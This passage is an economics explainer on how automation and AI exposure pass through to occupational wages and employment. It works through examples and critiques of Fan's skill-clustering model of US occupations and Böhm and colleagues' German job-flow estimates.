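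### Why similar occupations compete for the same workers

The entries in Θ come from Fan's model of occupational choice, in which each worker picks the occupation where their productivity multiplied by the wage rate is highest. Suppose a data analyst earns $100,000 and could earn $98,000 as a financial analyst or $60,000 as a welder. A 3% pay cut would make her switch to financial analysis, but she would not prefer welding to her current job until her pay fell by more than 40%. If most data analysts are like her, the number of data analysts depends heavily on financial analysts' pay and hardly at all on welders' pay.

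The model represents this by correlating a worker's productivity across similar occupations. A parameter ρ, between 0 and 1, sets the strength of the correlation. When ρ is 0, being good at data analysis doesn't predict being good at financial analysis. People who leave an occupation then spread over all the others in proportion to their size, so if there are as many welders as financial analysts, a data analyst who leaves is equally likely to end up in either job. The single elasticity of 3.12 used so far is based on ρ being 0, so it can be right about how many people move on average but badly wrong about where they go.

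In Fan's full model, each occupation uses cognitive, manual and interpersonal skills in its own proportions, so it belongs to more than one group. Two occupations compete more strongly for workers if they rely on the same skill and that skill transfers well between jobs. These "skills" summarize which occupations suit the same people, and they have not been measured in individual workers.

### Four occupations

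Fan illustrates the model with two cognitive and two manual occupations of equal size, labeled here as data analysts, financial analysts, assemblers and welders. Productivity is correlated within each pair but not between pairs. Fan estimates θ = 1.10 and, for cognitive skills, ρ = 0.77. Applying this ρ to both pairs gives the following row of Θ for data analysts.

| A 1% pay rise for | Change in the number of data analysts |
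|---|---|
| Data analysts | +2.67% |
| Financial analysts | −2.12% |
| Assemblers | −0.275% |
| Welders | −0.275% |

When data analysts' pay rises, about 79% of the people who move into the occupation are former financial analysts. θ now measures only how readily people move between the cognitive and manual groups, so it is much lower than 3.12.

Now suppose a technology lowers the wage employers would pay by 10% in both cognitive occupations, and raises it by 10% in both manual ones. Because the example is symmetric, cognitive wages will fall by some percentage x and manual wages will rise by x. From the row above, a 1% fall for both kinds of analyst and a 1% rise for both manual jobs changes the number of data analysts by −2.67 + 2.12 − 0.275 − 0.275, or −1.10%. The cognitive workforce therefore shrinks by 1.10x percent, and the demand equation becomes

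x + 1.10x/1.34 = 10.

The solution is x = 5.5, so about 55% of the shock passes through to wages.

Suppose instead that the technology lowers the wage offered to data analysts by 10% and raises the wage offered to financial analysts by 10%, with no change for manual workers. A 1% fall for data analysts and a 1% rise for financial analysts reduces the number of data analysts by about 4.78% (2.67 + 2.12, before rounding). The equation is now

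x + 4.78x/1.34 = 10,

and x is 2.2. Only about 22% of the shock passes through, because many data analysts can become financial analysts at little cost.

In general, the elasticity is θ for a shock that hits some groups harder than others, and θ/(1 − ρ) for a shock that hits some occupations harder than others within a group. A higher ρ therefore lowers pass-through within a group but doesn't change it between groups. If ρ were 0.48, Fan's estimate for manual skills, pass-through would be 39% instead of 22% within a group and still 55% between groups.

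### One occupation or two

Real shocks are rarely so symmetric. Suppose demand falls by 10% for data analysts and doesn't change for anyone else. We can split this shock into three parts that are easy to handle.

| Part of the shock | Data analysts | Financial analysts | Assemblers | Welders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common to all | −2.5% | −2.5% | −2.5% | −2.5% |
| Between the groups | −2.5% | −2.5% | +2.5% | +2.5% |
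| Inside the cognitive group | −5% | +5% | 0 | 0 |
| Total | −10% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The common part doesn't affect relative wages. Without it, data analysts face a relative shock of −7.5%. Of this, 2.5 points pass through at 55% and 5 points at 22%, so their wage falls by 1.37 + 1.09, or about 2.47%, relative to the average, which is 33% of the shock.

If demand falls by 10% for both kinds of analyst, the common part of the shock is −5%. The remaining −5% is the relative shock for each kind, and it lies entirely between the groups. Their relative wage falls by 2.75%, which is 55% of the relative shock.

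The two rates have different denominators, because the average falls further when the shock covers half the economy. Comparing analysts with manual workers avoids this problem. Data analysts' wages fall 3.8% relative to welders' when demand falls only for data analysts, and 5.5% when it falls for financial analysts too. Demand for data analysts falls by 10% in both cases, so the extra loss comes entirely from the lower demand for financial analysts, their best alternative. With a uniform elasticity of 3.12, the gap would be 3.0% in both cases. A model with a uniform elasticity cannot represent clustering, the tendency of a technology to affect occupations that need similar skills at the same time.

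The same method works for hundreds of occupations. Any shock can be split into patterns, each of which causes wage changes proportional to the pattern itself. Each pattern has its own effective elasticity λ (an eigenvalue) and passes through to wages at the rate σ/(σ + λ). A pattern that hits one broad family of occupations harder than another has a lower λ, and so a higher pass-through rate, than one that hits some occupations harder than their close neighbors. Fan finds that both automation and AI exposure in the United States consist disproportionately of low-λ patterns.

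These rates depend on whether workers who suit an occupation less well also produce less in it. Fan's main version of the model assumes that they produce just as much but find the work more tiring. If they produce less instead, people who change occupation add less to the supply of work in the new one, and every effective elasticity falls by 1, except the zero for a shock common to all occupations. Carpena and Galle subtract 1 in their formula for the same reason. In the example, pass-through inside a group rises only from 22% to 26%, but pass-through between groups rises from 55% to 93%, because the elasticity falls from 1.10 to 0.10. Fan therefore describes the main estimates as conservative.

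### Ripple effects on occupations that are not exposed

The four-occupation example also gives the wages of people whose work the technology doesn't affect. The table compares relative wages when nobody can change occupation with those after people move.

| Occupation | Only data analysts lose demand: no moves | After moves | Both kinds of analyst lose demand: no moves | After moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
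| Data analysts | −7.50% | −2.47% | −5.00% | −2.75% |
| Financial analysts | +2.50% | −0.28% | −5.00% | −2.75% |
| Assemblers and welders | +2.50% | +1.37% | +5.00% | +2.75% |

In the first case, financial analysts have no exposure. Their relative wage would have risen by 2.5% if data analysts had been unable to move, but it falls by 0.28% because of a ripple effect. About 4.6% of data analysts become financial analysts and push down pay there, which leads about 0.9% of financial analysts to leave for manual work. Assemblers and welders still gain, but only about half as much as they would have without the newcomers.

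Moving therefore spreads the loss across occupations but doesn't make it smaller on average, at least for small shocks, since the wage changes in the table average zero with or without moves. Acemoglu and colleagues prove a similar result in the task model, where ripple effects leave the average wage gain from a technology unchanged. They also prove that a shock to one group of workers never lowers another group's wage by more than it lowers the wage of the group directly affected.

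Their ripple effects start with employers, who change which group of workers does which task. Workers stay in their group, which is defined by characteristics such as education and age. If automation lowers assembly workers' pay, for example, some employers will give them tasks that warehouse workers used to do. Warehouse pay then falls, which makes it worthwhile to give warehouse workers some tasks from other groups, and so on. This chain is strongest between groups that are almost equally good at the same tasks. Fan's model doesn't include it, because employers there substitute between any two occupations equally easily. Similar occupations are therefore linked only through the workers who move between them.

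Böhm and colleagues obtain almost the same matrix as Fan from their model with switching costs. Their version first subtracts the average shock, as the split above did. In their model, higher demand for one occupation can also raise pay in close substitutes, because workers leave those occupations and the ones who remain become scarcer.

A wage change in one occupation can affect another even if workers can move between them in only one direction. Böhm and colleagues imagine that doctors can become plumbers but plumbers can't become doctors. If plumbers' pay rises, more doctors leave medicine. If doctors' pay rises, fewer doctors become plumbers, so there are fewer plumbers. In their model, these two changes are equally large when the occupations are the same size. A licensing rule that keeps outsiders out of an occupation therefore doesn't fully protect its workers from wage changes elsewhere.

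Ripples complicate most empirical studies, which compare exposed occupations with unexposed ones. In the first case above, a researcher would find a gap of 2.2% when comparing data analysts with financial analysts, but 3.8% when comparing them with welders. Financial analysts have absorbed more of the shock because their work is so similar to that of data analysts, which is also why they look like the better comparison group.

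### What workers recover by moving

Pass-through describes the wages of workers who stay in an occupation. Fan uses two steps to calculate the mobility gain of those who leave, and averages that gain over everyone who started in the occupation.

Suppose another occupation's wage rises by d relative to the worker's own. The share of workers who move there is d times the size of the cross-elasticity between the two. Someone who was indifferent between the two jobs before the shock is better off by d after moving. Multiplying the share who move by the gain for each, and adding up over all occupations whose wages have risen relative to the worker's own, gives

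mobility gain = sum of |cross-elasticity| × d².

The gap is squared because a wider gap makes more people move and makes each move worth more. The mobility gain is therefore a small share of the loss when the loss is small, and that share grows with the loss.

Suppose data analysts' pay falls by 10% and the other three wages don't change. The cross-elasticities above imply that 21.2% of data analysts become financial analysts and 5.5% go into manual work. Each mover gains 10%, which averages about 2.7% across the group, so data analysts as a group recover 27% of their loss. Now suppose financial analysts' pay also falls by 10%. Moving there no longer helps, so only the 5.5% who go into manual work gain. The group recovers 5.5% of its loss, about a fifth as much as before.

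Data analysts are just as well suited to financial analysis in the second case. They gain less from mobility because the gap is zero for the one occupation that many of them could easily enter, and wide only for occupations that few could easily enter. An average elasticity misses this because it gives wide and narrow gaps the same weight. Fan's own example is a data analyst threatened by AI, who could easily move into financial analysis but would find it just as exposed.

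The formula probably overstates the gain, because it assumes that everyone who moves was indifferent between the two occupations beforehand. A data analyst who initially earned 6% more than she could have as a financial analyst gains only about 4% by moving after a 10% pay cut. If these initial advantages are spread evenly between zero and 10%, the average mover gains half the gap, and the recovered shares fall to about 13% and 3%. The proportional effect of clustering stays the same.

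When a shock is small, workers who leave an occupation help those who stay far more than they help themselves. If demand falls by 10% for data analysts alone, 6.7% of them leave. Even by Fan's formula, the mobility gain is only about 0.18% of pay. But the departures make data analysts scarcer, so the relative wage of those who stay is 5 points higher than if nobody could move. If demand falls for both kinds of analyst, only 3.0% of data analysts leave, and those who stay gain just 2.25 points.

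## Estimates from United States occupations, 1980 to 2010

A table of supply elasticities for 306 occupations has 93,636 entries, too many to estimate one by one. Fan reduces them to four numbers. One measures how readily people move between kinds of skill, and the other three measure how well cognitive, manual and interpersonal skills transfer between jobs. Fan estimates these from the effects of automation in the United States after 1980, when pay and employment both fell in the occupations that were easiest to automate with machines and software.

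### Placing 306 occupations by skill

The entries in the table then follow from how similar the occupations are. To measure similarity, Fan condenses 218 O*NET ratings of each occupation's skills, knowledge and activities into three scales. He uses principal component analysis, which finds the few combinations of ratings that explain most of the differences between occupations. He identifies the cognitive scale by knowledge of mathematics, the manual scale by mechanical knowledge, and the interpersonal scale by social perceptiveness. Together the scales account for 58% of the variation in the ratings (36% cognitive, 15% manual and 7% interpersonal).

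Fan rescales each score to run from 0 to 1, weights it by how much variation its scale explains, and converts the results into shares that add up to 1.

| Occupation | Cognitive | Manual | Interpersonal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 0.79 | 0.07 | 0.14 |
| Electrical engineers | 0.73 | 0.19 | 0.08 |
| Chief executives | 0.71 | 0.11 | 0.18 |
| Licensed practical nurses | 0.52 | 0.26 | 0.22 |
| Textile machine operators | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.01 |

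Surprisingly, the model rates textile machine operators' work as slightly more cognitive than manual. Their manual score is about twice their cognitive score on the 0-to-1 scales, but the model gives the cognitive scale 2.3 times as much weight. It may therefore overstate how similar factory and office workers are.

Automation exposure rises with an occupation's manual score and falls with its cognitive score, while the reverse holds for AI exposure. Each technology therefore affects a different cluster of similar occupations.

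### Pay and employment after 1980

For pay, Fan uses the Panel Study of Income Dynamics (PSID), a survey that has followed American families since 1968, with wages from 1976 to 2019. The estimating equation is

ln wage = β × automation exposure + worker-by-occupation effect + controls,

with a separate β for each year. The worker-by-occupation effect is a constant for each spell a person spends in an occupation. It absorbs how good that person is at that job, so β reflects only how pay changed while people stayed in the same occupation.

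With this method, the relative wages of fully exposed occupations had fallen by 60 log points by 2019. The estimated fall is only 30 log points with a constant for each occupation and no constants for workers. The composition bias discussed earlier explains the difference. Including separate constants for workers and occupations gives an estimate in between, because it accounts for people who are productive in any job but not for people who are unusually good at the job they stayed in.

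The estimate of 60 log points compares a fully exposed occupation, in which machines could do every task, with one in which they could do none. Differences between real occupations are smaller. Textile machine operators have an automation score of 0.51 and chief executives 0.03, so the predicted gap between them is 0.48 × 60, or about 29 log points (25%).

The wages of more and less exposed occupations moved together until 1985 and then diverged steadily. The effects are almost the same for men and women. The wage effect shrinks by about a quarter when Fan allows the pay advantage of education to change over time. Fan leaves this control out of the main estimates, arguing that new workers can respond to a larger pay advantage by studying more and choosing other occupations.

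That choice affects the pass-through estimate. If the missing quarter reflects a general rise in graduates' pay unrelated to automation, the true wage effect is a quarter smaller. The same employment changes would imply a uniform supply elasticity of about 4.2 instead of 3.12, and pass-through of about 24% instead of 30%.

The employment data come from the Census for 1980 and 2000 and the American Community Survey for 2010. By 2010, the most exposed occupations' share of employment had fallen by about 100 log points (63%) relative to that of unexposed occupations. Because pay fell too, Fan concludes that employers wanted fewer workers in these occupations.

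### The supply elasticities

Fan estimates the four numbers by fitting the model to employment changes in the 306 occupations for eight groups of workers, defined by race and sex. Everyone in an occupation faces the same wage change, but the groups started out in different jobs, so the model predicts that they will respond differently. White men, many of whom did manual work, moved least in response to automation. This is the main reason Fan estimates that manual skills transfer poorly between jobs.

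The table gives the results for two periods, with standard errors in parentheses. Fan uses the 1980–2000 column for all later calculations.

| Estimate | 1980–2000 | 1980–2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform elasticity (no skill differences) | 3.12 (0.20) | 2.85 (0.20) |
| Elasticity between skills, θ | 1.10 (0.23) | 1.02 (0.50) |
| Transferability of cognitive skill, ρ | 0.77 (0.13) | 0.76 (0.17) |
| Transferability of interpersonal skill, ρ | 0.75 (0.13) | 0.72 (0.19) |
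| Transferability of manual skill, ρ | 0.48 (0.18) | 0.44 (0.23) |

The elasticity between occupations that use the same skill is θ/(1 − ρ), or 4.8 for cognitive, 4.4 for interpersonal and 2.1 for manual skills. θ falls from 3.12 to 1.10, and Fan infers from this that about two-thirds of movement between occupations is between those that use the same skill.

These within-skill elasticities are very uncertain, because they change a lot with small changes in ρ when ρ is close to 1. Fan gives no standard errors for them. Moving ρ by one standard error in each direction, with θ fixed, gives a range of 3.1 to 11 for cognitive skills and 1.6 to 3.2 for manual skills. The two values of ρ differ by 0.29, which is only about 1.3 times the standard error of the difference if the two estimates are independent, so the evidence that cognitive skills transfer better than manual ones is suggestive at best.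 The standard errors of ρ also appear to leave out the error in the PSID wage changes, which are themselves estimates.

The low elasticity between skills is estimated more precisely, but it depends on letting occupations mix skills. When Fan instead assigned each occupation to a single group, the elasticity between groups was 2.05 with groups based on skill and 2.67 with groups based on broad sector, and most occupations were no closer substitutes within their group than outside it. With these values, pass-through for a shock that hits one whole group would be 33 to 40%, compared with 55% when θ is 1.10. Fan attributes the results to rigid groups, which separate similar occupations and combine different ones. This is plausible, since a financial analyst's work is mostly cognitive but about a fifth interpersonal. Even so, the strength of the clustering effect depends on how the model defines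 similarity.

Carpena and Galle provide some independent support. They sorted occupations into routine and nonroutine groups and found that workers usually move more readily within a group than between groups. They also found that mobility tends to fall with age.

### How clustered the shocks are

Any shock can be split into patterns, each with its own effective elasticity. Given the estimated skills, the most rigid patterns have elasticities of 1.8 to 2.0, which implies wage pass-through of 40 to 43%. The single most rigid pattern contrasts highly manual occupations with highly cognitive ones. It accounts for 23% of the variation in automation exposure and 44% of the variation in AI exposure.

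For comparison, Fan examines two other sources of changing demand, Chinese import competition and population aging. The largest part of the import shock, 34%, falls on a pattern with an elasticity of 2.1. Much of the demographic shock falls on patterns with elasticities above 2.5. Fan argues that workers could adjust to these shocks more easily. Chinese imports affected engineers and managers as well as production workers, and a childcare worker could move into care for the elderly.

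The contrast with trade is weaker than this suggests. The elasticity of 2.1 for trade implies pass-through of 39%, almost the same as for the most rigid patterns. The contrast with aging is clearer, since its elasticity of 2.5 implies pass-through of 35%. The measures are also not directly comparable, because the automation and AI shares describe exposure scores, which Fan's method treats as proportional to wage changes, while the trade and aging measures describe changes in demand. Converting wage changes into demand shocks gives more weight to the flexible patterns, so it would make the automation and AI shares somewhat lower.

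### Pass-through by occupation

With a uniform elasticity, pass-through is 30% in every occupation. When the model includes skills, pass-through ranges from 20% to 50%, with a mean of 35.3% for automation and 36.7% for AI.

Production and transportation workers have some of the highest pass-through rates, at 40 to 45%, because the other jobs that suit them best are also open to automation. Suppose a technology lowers the wage employers would pay by 30% relative to other occupations. With 45% pass-through, the relative wage falls by 13.5%, compared with 9% at the uniform rate and 10.6% for an occupation at the automation average. Clustering therefore matters much more for production workers than for the typical occupation. Employment falls less at 45% pass-through than at the uniform rate, by about 22% instead of 28% under the linear formula, because fewer workers find better jobs elsewhere.

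Fan estimates that, among production workers with similar exposure, the pass-through from automation to wages was 38% for women and close to 45% for men. Women's employment in 1980 covered a wider range of skills, which gave them more options for leaving exposed occupations.

The 20 to 50% range is a prediction of the model, not a result of measuring pay and employment separately in each occupation. Fan calculates an occupation's wage change by multiplying its exposure score by β, then uses the estimated elasticities to predict employment changes from those wage changes. Licensed practical nurses, with an automation score of 0.47, are therefore assigned almost the same wage loss as textile machine operators, regardless of what happened to nurses' actual pay. The average response is based on data, but the differences between occupations depend on the skill map and the exposure scores.

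For the same reason, clustering does not explain why the measured wage losses from automation were large. The PSID estimates would be the same with or without clustering, but the demand shock inferred from them would differ. A 13.5% relative wage loss implies a 30% shock if pass-through is 45%, and a 45% shock if it is 30%. Clustering leads to a larger wage loss only when predicting the effect of a given shock.

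For AI, pass-through is highest in the least exposed occupations, at 40 to 45%, compared with about 35% in highly exposed ones. When AI lowers demand for cognitive work, relative demand for other work rises. Many of the occupations that gain rely on manual or interpersonal skills, so few displaced analysts can enter them and erode the wage gains. A 10% relative rise in demand at 42% pass-through raises pay by 4.2%, while a 10% relative fall at 35% lowers it by 3.5%.

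Fan concludes that AI produces larger wage gains for the winners than losses for the losers. That is true for shocks of equal size, but the gains and losses also depend on the size of each shock. Fan also calls the winning occupations "AI-complementary", but a low exposure score means only that AI can't do the work, not that it makes the workers more valuable. Pay in these occupations rises relative to the average because demand falls in other occupations.

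### What workers recovered by moving

Fan estimates how much workers recover by changing occupation when the relative wage in their original occupation falls by 40 log points (33%). They recover about 20% of the loss (8 log points) if the cause is automation and about 27% (11 log points) if it is AI. The uniform model predicts 30% (about 12 log points). Workers recover more from AI in Fan's model because cognitive skills transfer better, but the standard errors leave that difference in transferability uncertain.

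The 20% figure applies only to very large losses. Gains from mobility grow roughly with the square of the loss, so workers who lose 10 log points would recover about 5% of that loss.

Even the 20% may be too high for people who already had a job when automation arrived. An occupation can shrink because its workers leave or because young people never enter it, and the Census comparison counts both. Someone who became a nurse in 1995 instead of a machinist reduced the number of machinists but didn't recover any lost wages. If new entrants accounted for much of the change, the estimated elasticities overstate how easily established workers can move. Carpena and Galle's finding that mobility declines with age also suggests this.

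Mobility also did little to reduce differences between demographic groups. If nobody had been able to move, automation would have lowered Black men's average wages by 5.2 log points more than white men's between 1980 and 2010, and Hispanic men's by 4.5 points more. The gain from mobility was between 1.15 and 1.48 points for every group. The uniform model overstates the gain by 23% for white men and understates it by 10% for white women.

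### How much depends on σ

Unlike the supply elasticities, every pass-through rate depends on the demand elasticity σ. Fan uses a value of 1.34 for σ instead of estimating it. That value comes from *Occupational Exposure to Capital-Embodied Technical Change* (Caunedo, Jaume and Keller, 2023), a study of how cheaper equipment affected American workers between 1984 and 2015.

Caunedo and colleagues divided the economy into nine broad occupations and asked how spending on each one's output changes with its price. These prices aren't observed, so they inferred them from wages and equipment costs. Prices also respond to demand, which would bias a simple comparison, so they used only the price changes predicted from the cost of the equipment each occupation had used in 1984. Their estimate was 1.34, with a standard error of 0.061, compared with 1.11 from the simple comparison. They also cite an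 estimate of 1.78 by Burstein, Morales and Vogel, and two estimates below 1.

The table shows how pass-through would change with other values. The last column is for occupations with a rate of 45% in Fan's results, such as some production jobs.

| Demand elasticity (σ) | Uniform supply elasticity of 3.12 | Occupation at 45% in Fan's results |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 14% | 23% |
| 1.11 | 26% | 40% |
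| 1.34 | 30% | 45% |
| 1.78 | 36% | 52% |
| 3 | 49% | 65% |

Using a σ of 1.78 instead of 1.34 raises the uniform rate from 30% to 36%, about as much as clustering adds on average. Clustering raises pass-through for production workers at every σ in the table, but the estimated level of pass-through is only as reliable as the estimate of σ. The standard error on 1.34 understates the uncertainty in σ, because published estimates differ by far more than that error.

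The borrowed value is also slightly mismatched to the formula, because Caunedo and colleagues estimated substitution between the outputs of occupations, which combine workers and equipment, while pass-through depends on demand for the workers. The mismatch makes little difference to the result. If equipment accounts for a quarter of an occupation's costs, their average estimates of how easily equipment replaces workers (1.5 in low- and middle-skill occupations and 0.81 in high-skill ones) imply demand elasticities for workers of 1.38 and 1.21. Uniform pass-through is then 31% and 28%, respectively.

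The number of occupations probably matters more. Employers can substitute between two kinds of analyst more easily than between all professionals and all machine operators. An elasticity for nine broad occupations may therefore be too low for 306 detailed ones, and Fan's pass-through rates would then be too low as well.

Caunedo and colleagues also estimate a supply elasticity of only 0.30, which combined with their σ would imply pass-through of 82%. Part of the gap with Fan's 3.12 arises because 0.30 measures effective work. The corresponding elasticity for the number of workers is 1.30, which gives 51%. The rest of the gap probably reflects the method. Caunedo and colleagues inferred mobility from how much pay varies among similar workers, assuming that a wide spread means people differ greatly in which occupation suits them. Pay also varies for other reasons, such as general ability or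 a generous employer, so the method can make workers look less mobile than they are. Fan's estimate uses actual changes in employment, which makes it the better guide to adjustment over two or three decades.

### Whether less suitable workers produce less

The results so far come from Fan's main version of the model, in which less suitable workers produce as much as more suitable ones. In the alternative version, where they produce less, pass-through ranges from 20% to 70%. The occupations most exposed to automation have pass-through of 60 to 65%, and the uniform rate rises to 39%.

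Fan's own wage estimates suggest that the truth is between the two versions. In the main version, everyone in an occupation earns the same wage, so average pay can't change when less productive workers leave. But the estimated wage decline doubled when Fan followed the same workers over time, and Fan attributes this to less productive workers leaving. Productivity must therefore affect pay to some extent. One of Fan's appendices assumes that it does for half of all workers. If σ is right, pass-through is then probably higher than the main estimates.

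### Whether automation exposure isolates demand

Exposure can be used to estimate labor supply only if it is unrelated to other changes in people's willingness or ability to do the work. Fan calls this the exclusion restriction and defends it with three observations: the score measures what machines can do, wages and employment fell together, and wages did not diverge before 1985.

Falling wages show that lower demand had the larger effect, but supply could also have changed. Between 1980 and 2010, many more Americans went to college and many women entered professional jobs. Suppose an occupation's wage falls by 3.0% and its employment by 9.4%. The implied supply elasticity is about 3.12. But if two percentage points of the employment decline came from young people turning away from factory work for reasons other than pay, the elasticity is only about 2.5, and pass-through is 35% instead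 of 30%.

Other causes of falling demand are less of a problem for the estimates. If Chinese imports also reduced demand for machine operators, pay and employment would both fall, and workers' response to the lower pay would still be a measure of their mobility. The estimated supply elasticity would be correct, but Fan would be wrong to attribute the whole wage decline to automation.

Fan's exposure scores may also be inaccurate because they come from ChatGPT's ratings of modern task descriptions. An occupation that has lost most of its routine tasks since 1980 may look less exposed than it was then. ChatGPT was also trained on a great deal of writing about which jobs have declined. If it rates tasks as automatable partly because it learned that the occupation shrank, the scores will reflect every cause of the decline, including changes in supply. In their favor, the automation scores rise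 with the older routine-task index and with a measure based on automation patents, and the AI scores have a correlation of 0.825 with the ratings by Eloundou and co-authors.

### What the AI figures assume

The AI results are projections, because AI's full effect on the labor market has not yet appeared. Fan assumes that AI exposure changes wages exactly as automation exposure did by 2010, so an AI score of 0.5 lowers relative pay by as much as an automation score of 0.5 did. Fan then uses the estimated elasticities to calculate the employment changes.

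The size of the assumed wage effect has little influence on pass-through, because wages and employment change roughly in proportion. It affects mobility gains more, because workers recover a larger share of a larger loss. If AI lowers relative pay by half as much as Fan assumes, the share they recover falls from 27% to roughly 14%.

A more serious problem is the assumption that every exposed occupation loses demand in proportion to its score. As the theory showed, cheaper technology can raise demand for an occupation's workers if customers buy enough extra output. If AI lowers demand for some cognitive occupations and raises it for similar ones, many workers could move from the first group to the second. With the elasticity of 4.8 for cognitive skills, pass-through would then be about 22%, compared with Fan's average of 37%.

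## Estimates from German workers' job changes

Fan judges how close two occupations are by comparing the skills they need, whereas Böhm and colleagues use workers' actual moves between occupations. They estimate from German social security records how employment in each of 120 occupations responds to pay in every other. The supply elasticities range from about 0.4 for physicians to 3.8 for nursery teachers. A fall in demand for physicians alone would therefore mainly lower their pay, whereas a fall in demand for nursery teachers alone would mainly reduce the number employed.

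### Reading elasticities from moves

Past moves between occupations are some evidence of which workers are close to leaving one, which nobody can observe directly. Suppose a quarter of bookkeepers become payroll clerks within five years and hardly any become nurses. Many of the remaining bookkeepers probably came close to becoming payroll clerks too, but slightly higher pay for nurses won't draw many more bookkeepers into nursing.

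To turn this into a formula, write πᵢⱼ for the share of people starting in occupation i who work in occupation j five years later. People who stay count too, as a "move" from i to i. Write τᵢ for occupation i's share of employment. Then

own-elasticity of j = φ × Σᵢ τᵢ πᵢⱼ (1 − πᵢⱼ) / τⱼ

cross-elasticity of j with respect to k's pay = −φ × Σᵢ τᵢ πᵢⱼ πᵢₖ / τⱼ

where Σᵢ adds up over all starting occupations. The multiplier φ measures how strongly workers respond to pay in general. (The paper calls it θ, but it isn't itself a supply elasticity.)

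The product πᵢⱼ(1 − πᵢⱼ) is largest when half the people from an origin choose occupation j, and zero when all or none of them do. The product πᵢⱼπᵢₖ is large when many people from the same origin choose j and many others choose k. That origin can be a third occupation. If many shop assistants become bookkeepers and many others become payroll clerks, higher pay for payroll clerks will draw some shop assistants away from bookkeeping, even if no bookkeeper ever changes jobs.

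The following flows are invented. They describe three occupations of equal size, so the employment shares cancel.

| Starting occupation | Bookkeeper after five years | Payroll clerk after five years | Nurse after five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bookkeeper | 70% | 25% | 5% |
| Payroll clerk | 25% | 70% | 5% |
| Nurse | 5% | 5% | 90% |

For bookkeepers, the own-elasticity before multiplying by φ is 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.25 × 0.75 + 0.05 × 0.95, or 0.445. The cross-elasticity with payroll clerks is −(0.7 × 0.25 + 0.25 × 0.7 + 0.05 × 0.05), or about −0.353, and with nurses it is −0.093. With φ at the German estimate of 4.78, a 1% pay cut for bookkeepers alone lowers their number by about 2.1%. If payroll clerks' pay also falls by 1%, the number of bookkeepers falls by only 0.4%, because the job that most departing bookkeepers would move to also pays less.

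### The records and the instrument

The data are a 2% sample of social security records, which cover about 80% of the German workforce but leave out civil servants and the self-employed. For the historical estimates, Böhm and colleagues use about 600,000 men aged 25 to 59 who worked full time in West Germany. They calculate the flows from moves between 1975 and 1984 and use them to explain changes in pay and employment from 1985 to 2010.

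The estimates measure an occupation's wage by the pay growth of people who stay in it from one year to the next, which removes much of the composition bias. The records omit earnings above the ceiling for social security contributions, which affects 31% of graduates' wages. These earnings are filled in with statistical estimates, so wage changes in highly paid occupations such as medicine are less certain.

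The flows determine which elasticities are large and which are small, but not φ. Estimating φ requires wage changes that come from demand alone, because workers' own preferences also change wages. Böhm and colleagues isolate these with an instrument, a variable that should affect demand for an occupation but not people's willingness to do the work. In surveys from 1979 and 1985–86, German workers reported which tasks they did. For each occupation, the instrument is

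routine tasks + manual tasks − analytical tasks.

Demand generally fell after 1985 in occupations with high values. The elasticities are then used to predict how these demand changes affect wages, including wages in similar occupations.

The estimate of φ is 4.78, with a standard error of 1.30, which implies an average supply elasticity of about 2.1. With a demand elasticity σ of 2.1, which the authors take from earlier research, average pass-through is about 50%. The 95% confidence interval for φ runs from about 2.2 to 7.3, which corresponds to average pass-through from 68% down to 40%. If young Germans were also turning to analytical work for reasons other than pay, the estimate of φ is too high and the implied pass-through is too low.

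To check the method, Böhm and colleagues split the predicted employment changes into three parts: the response to an occupation's own pay at the average elasticity, the adjustment for occupations with above- or below-average elasticities, and the response to pay in other occupations. If the model is right, all three should have the same multiplier. In a simple regression without the instrument, the multipliers are 4.09, 4.07 and 4.02, which supports the method. Their standard errors are around 1, so agreement this close is partly luck, but each part clearly helps to explain employment.

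Leaving out pay in other occupations lowers the estimated multiplier to 1.8. Workers then look unresponsive to pay because wages in similar occupations, which are their alternatives, tended to move together.

Another estimate of φ uses changes in where established workers moved as relative wages changed, so it leaves out young people who never enter an occupation. It is 4.03, close to the main estimate, but its standard error of 2.54 is too large to rule out zero.

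### Which occupations are hard to enter or leave

The elasticities in the table are those from the flows, multiplied by 4.78. The last column uses the formula σ/(σ + θ), with σ = 2.1, for a shock that affects only that occupation.

| Occupation | Supply elasticity | Pass-through |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians, dentists, vets and pharmacists | 0.4 | 86% |
| Bank specialists | 0.6 | 77% |
| Nurses and midwives | 0.8 | 73% |
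| Data processing specialists | 1.7 | 56% |
| Motor vehicle drivers | 1.8 | 54% |
| Salespersons | 2.9 | 42% |
| Assistants (no further specification) | 3.4 | 38% |
| Nursery teachers and child nurses | 3.8 | 36% |

The highest elasticities are less reliable because they come from small occupations. Medical receptionists have almost the same elasticity as nursery teachers, but each occupation employed at most about 0.02% of the men in the data in 1985, or a few dozen people in the sample. When Böhm and colleagues include moves into and out of unemployment, the receptionists' elasticity before multiplying by φ falls from 0.80 to 0.46. The figures for salespersons and assistants, which are much larger groups, barely change.

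Occupations that require licenses or standardized certificates tend to have lower own-elasticities, as do those with more graduates and more analytical work. This is a correlation, so it doesn't show how much mobility would rise if Germany abolished a license. Physicians, for example, need a license, but they also train for many years and would give up high pay by leaving. Low mobility raises the pass-through to wages of both increases and decreases in demand. Demand for physicians grew strongly after 1985, and their pay rose by more than 5% a year while their employment grew only modestly. A fall in demand would have reduced their pay unusually sharply.

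Most cross-elasticities are close to zero, but a few are large. A 1% pay rise for home wardens and social work teachers lowers the number of nursery teachers by about 2.2%, and a 1% rise for office specialists lowers the number of typists by about 0.9%. Cross-elasticities are generally lower between occupations with different mixes of analytical, routine and manual work.

Task distance is a rough guide, however. Sheet metal workers and tile setters are very close on this measure because it covers only broad kinds of task, not the materials they work with or the training they need. Observed job moves also reflect the barriers created by differences in materials and training.

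### What drove employment growth

Böhm and colleagues attribute about 60% of the variation in employment growth between 1985 and 2010 to demand shocks, over 20% to differences in elasticities across occupations, and the remaining 20% or so to shifts in labor supply. To get these figures, they first predict employment using demand shocks and the same elasticities for every occupation, which accounts for 64% of the variation. The share rises to 86% if they add supply shifts and to 85% if they instead let elasticities differ, and with both changes the model reproduces employment exactly.

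The model fits perfectly because the paper defines supply shifts as the employment changes that the rest of the model doesn't explain, so the fit isn't evidence for the model. The share attributed to demand is also partly built in, because the paper calculates each demand shock as the wage change plus the employment change divided by σ, which includes the outcome the shock is used to explain. The decomposition is stronger evidence that differences in elasticities matter than it is for the exact contribution of demand.

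### When close substitutes lose demand together

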